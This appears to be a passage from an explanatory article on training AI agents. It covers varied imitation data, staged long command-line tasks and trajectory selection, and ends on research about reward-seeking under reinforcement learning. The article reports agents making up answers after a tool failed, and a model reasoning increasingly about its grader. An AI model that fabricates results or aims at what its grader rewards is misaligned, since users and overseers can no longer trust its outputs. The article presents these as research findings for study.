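The training tasks help explain this. The order of the tools never changed in training, so an agent that memorized the order earned the same reward as one that read the tool descriptions, and GRPO, which compares rewards, couldn't favour either one. But in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the problems kept combining functions in different ways, so a memorized sequence would have failed.

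Lv and colleagues then added variety to the imitation data by altering 30% of the trajectories. In some, they reworded tool names and descriptions. In others, they inserted unexpected responses and showed how to recover, or made the task impossible and showed the agent refusing. The table gives the change in accuracy from the normal test, in percentage points. The last column is the share of impossible tasks that the agent refused.

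| Training | Familiar tool now forbidden | Told to switch to another tool | Order of tools reversed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Ordinary imitation | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| Unexpected responses only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Impossible tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
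| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The untrained model's small losses don't show that it is robust, because it did worse on the normal test and so had less accuracy to lose. Most single alterations helped mainly with the problem they resembled, but rewording the tools also removed most of the loss from the reversed order. The agents had probably relied on familiar names, and the rewording made them use the descriptions instead.

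When a necessary tool failed permanently, making the task impossible, the agent trained with GRPO often noted the failure in its reasoning but still made up an answer. Every training task had a solution, so refusing could never earn the reward for a correct answer. Lv and colleagues tried the altered data only with imitation, so it is unknown whether the data would help GRPO as much.

### Long tasks that grow in stages

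Varied training requires many environments, and developers increasingly have language models build them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system that turns real professional problems into long command-line tasks.

After building a task, the system has a separate agent attempt it and checks how much of the intended work was necessary. For example, a task meant to make the agent write a function may come with most of that function already in the environment, so the agent only has to change one number. In such cases, the system rebuilds the task so that the agent has to do the intended work.

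Next, the system expands the task in stages, building each version on the last accepted one. It adds requirements that serve the same goal but that the existing solution doesn't meet, and it makes the new work depend on earlier results. For example, a task to find out why a program is slow could grow to include fixing it, and then to require that the fix work on new data.

Zou and colleagues created 1,535 tasks and collected 2,852 trajectories from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The trajectories averaged 52.8 turns, compared with 3.9 to 15.6 for nine other collections. Training was by imitation, with no reinforcement learning. The student, Qwen3.5-27B, improved on all 12 benchmarks, including these:

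| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench, business automation | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| VitaBench, everyday services | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench, airline customer service | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 84.9% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 86.7% | 93.3% |

The gains therefore extended to agentic tasks quite unlike the training data. The evidence that general reasoning improved is weaker, because the gain on AIME was only two problems out of 30.

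None of this isolates the effect of growing the tasks in stages, because the student also learned from a stronger teacher and had tasks from 25 professional fields. Training one copy of the model on the original tasks and another on the grown versions, with the same number of tokens for each, could measure that effect.

The teacher solved only half of a sample of 100 tasks, but Zou and colleagues kept 93% of all its trajectories, so many of the examples probably ended in failure. Imitation has the same credit problem as GRPO, because the student copies the teacher's bad steps along with the good ones.

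In one case, both versions of the model had 12 hours to combine 3D measurements of a scene from several viewpoints. The original model stopped after 12 minutes because it had scored well on a test it designed itself. The trained model kept experimenting, found that its method missed parts of the scene, and finished with a hidden score 27% higher than the original model's.

Models can learn to persist for too long. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied how much of each teacher trajectory a model imitated. Training on the first 12,000 tokens produced a model that solved 29 Terminal-Bench tasks, while training on the first 16,000 took longer and produced one that solved 26. Models trained on short beginnings tended to stop too early, and those trained on long stretches tended to continue too long.

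Training on selected trajectories helped more than training on all of them. Dang and colleagues first trained a model on short beginnings of trajectories, then only on the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. With half of the long data, the model still succeeded 122 times.

### What varied training favours

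Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose first author is Teun van der Weij, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The variety of the training environments could be one such pressure. A habit that helps in all of 1,000 environments is rewarded far more often than one that helps in only one of them. Reading the tool descriptions is useful across environments, but so is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and aiming for that. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was rare at the start. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned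 about its grader more and more during a training run. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking, but the run didn't test whether variety adds to it.
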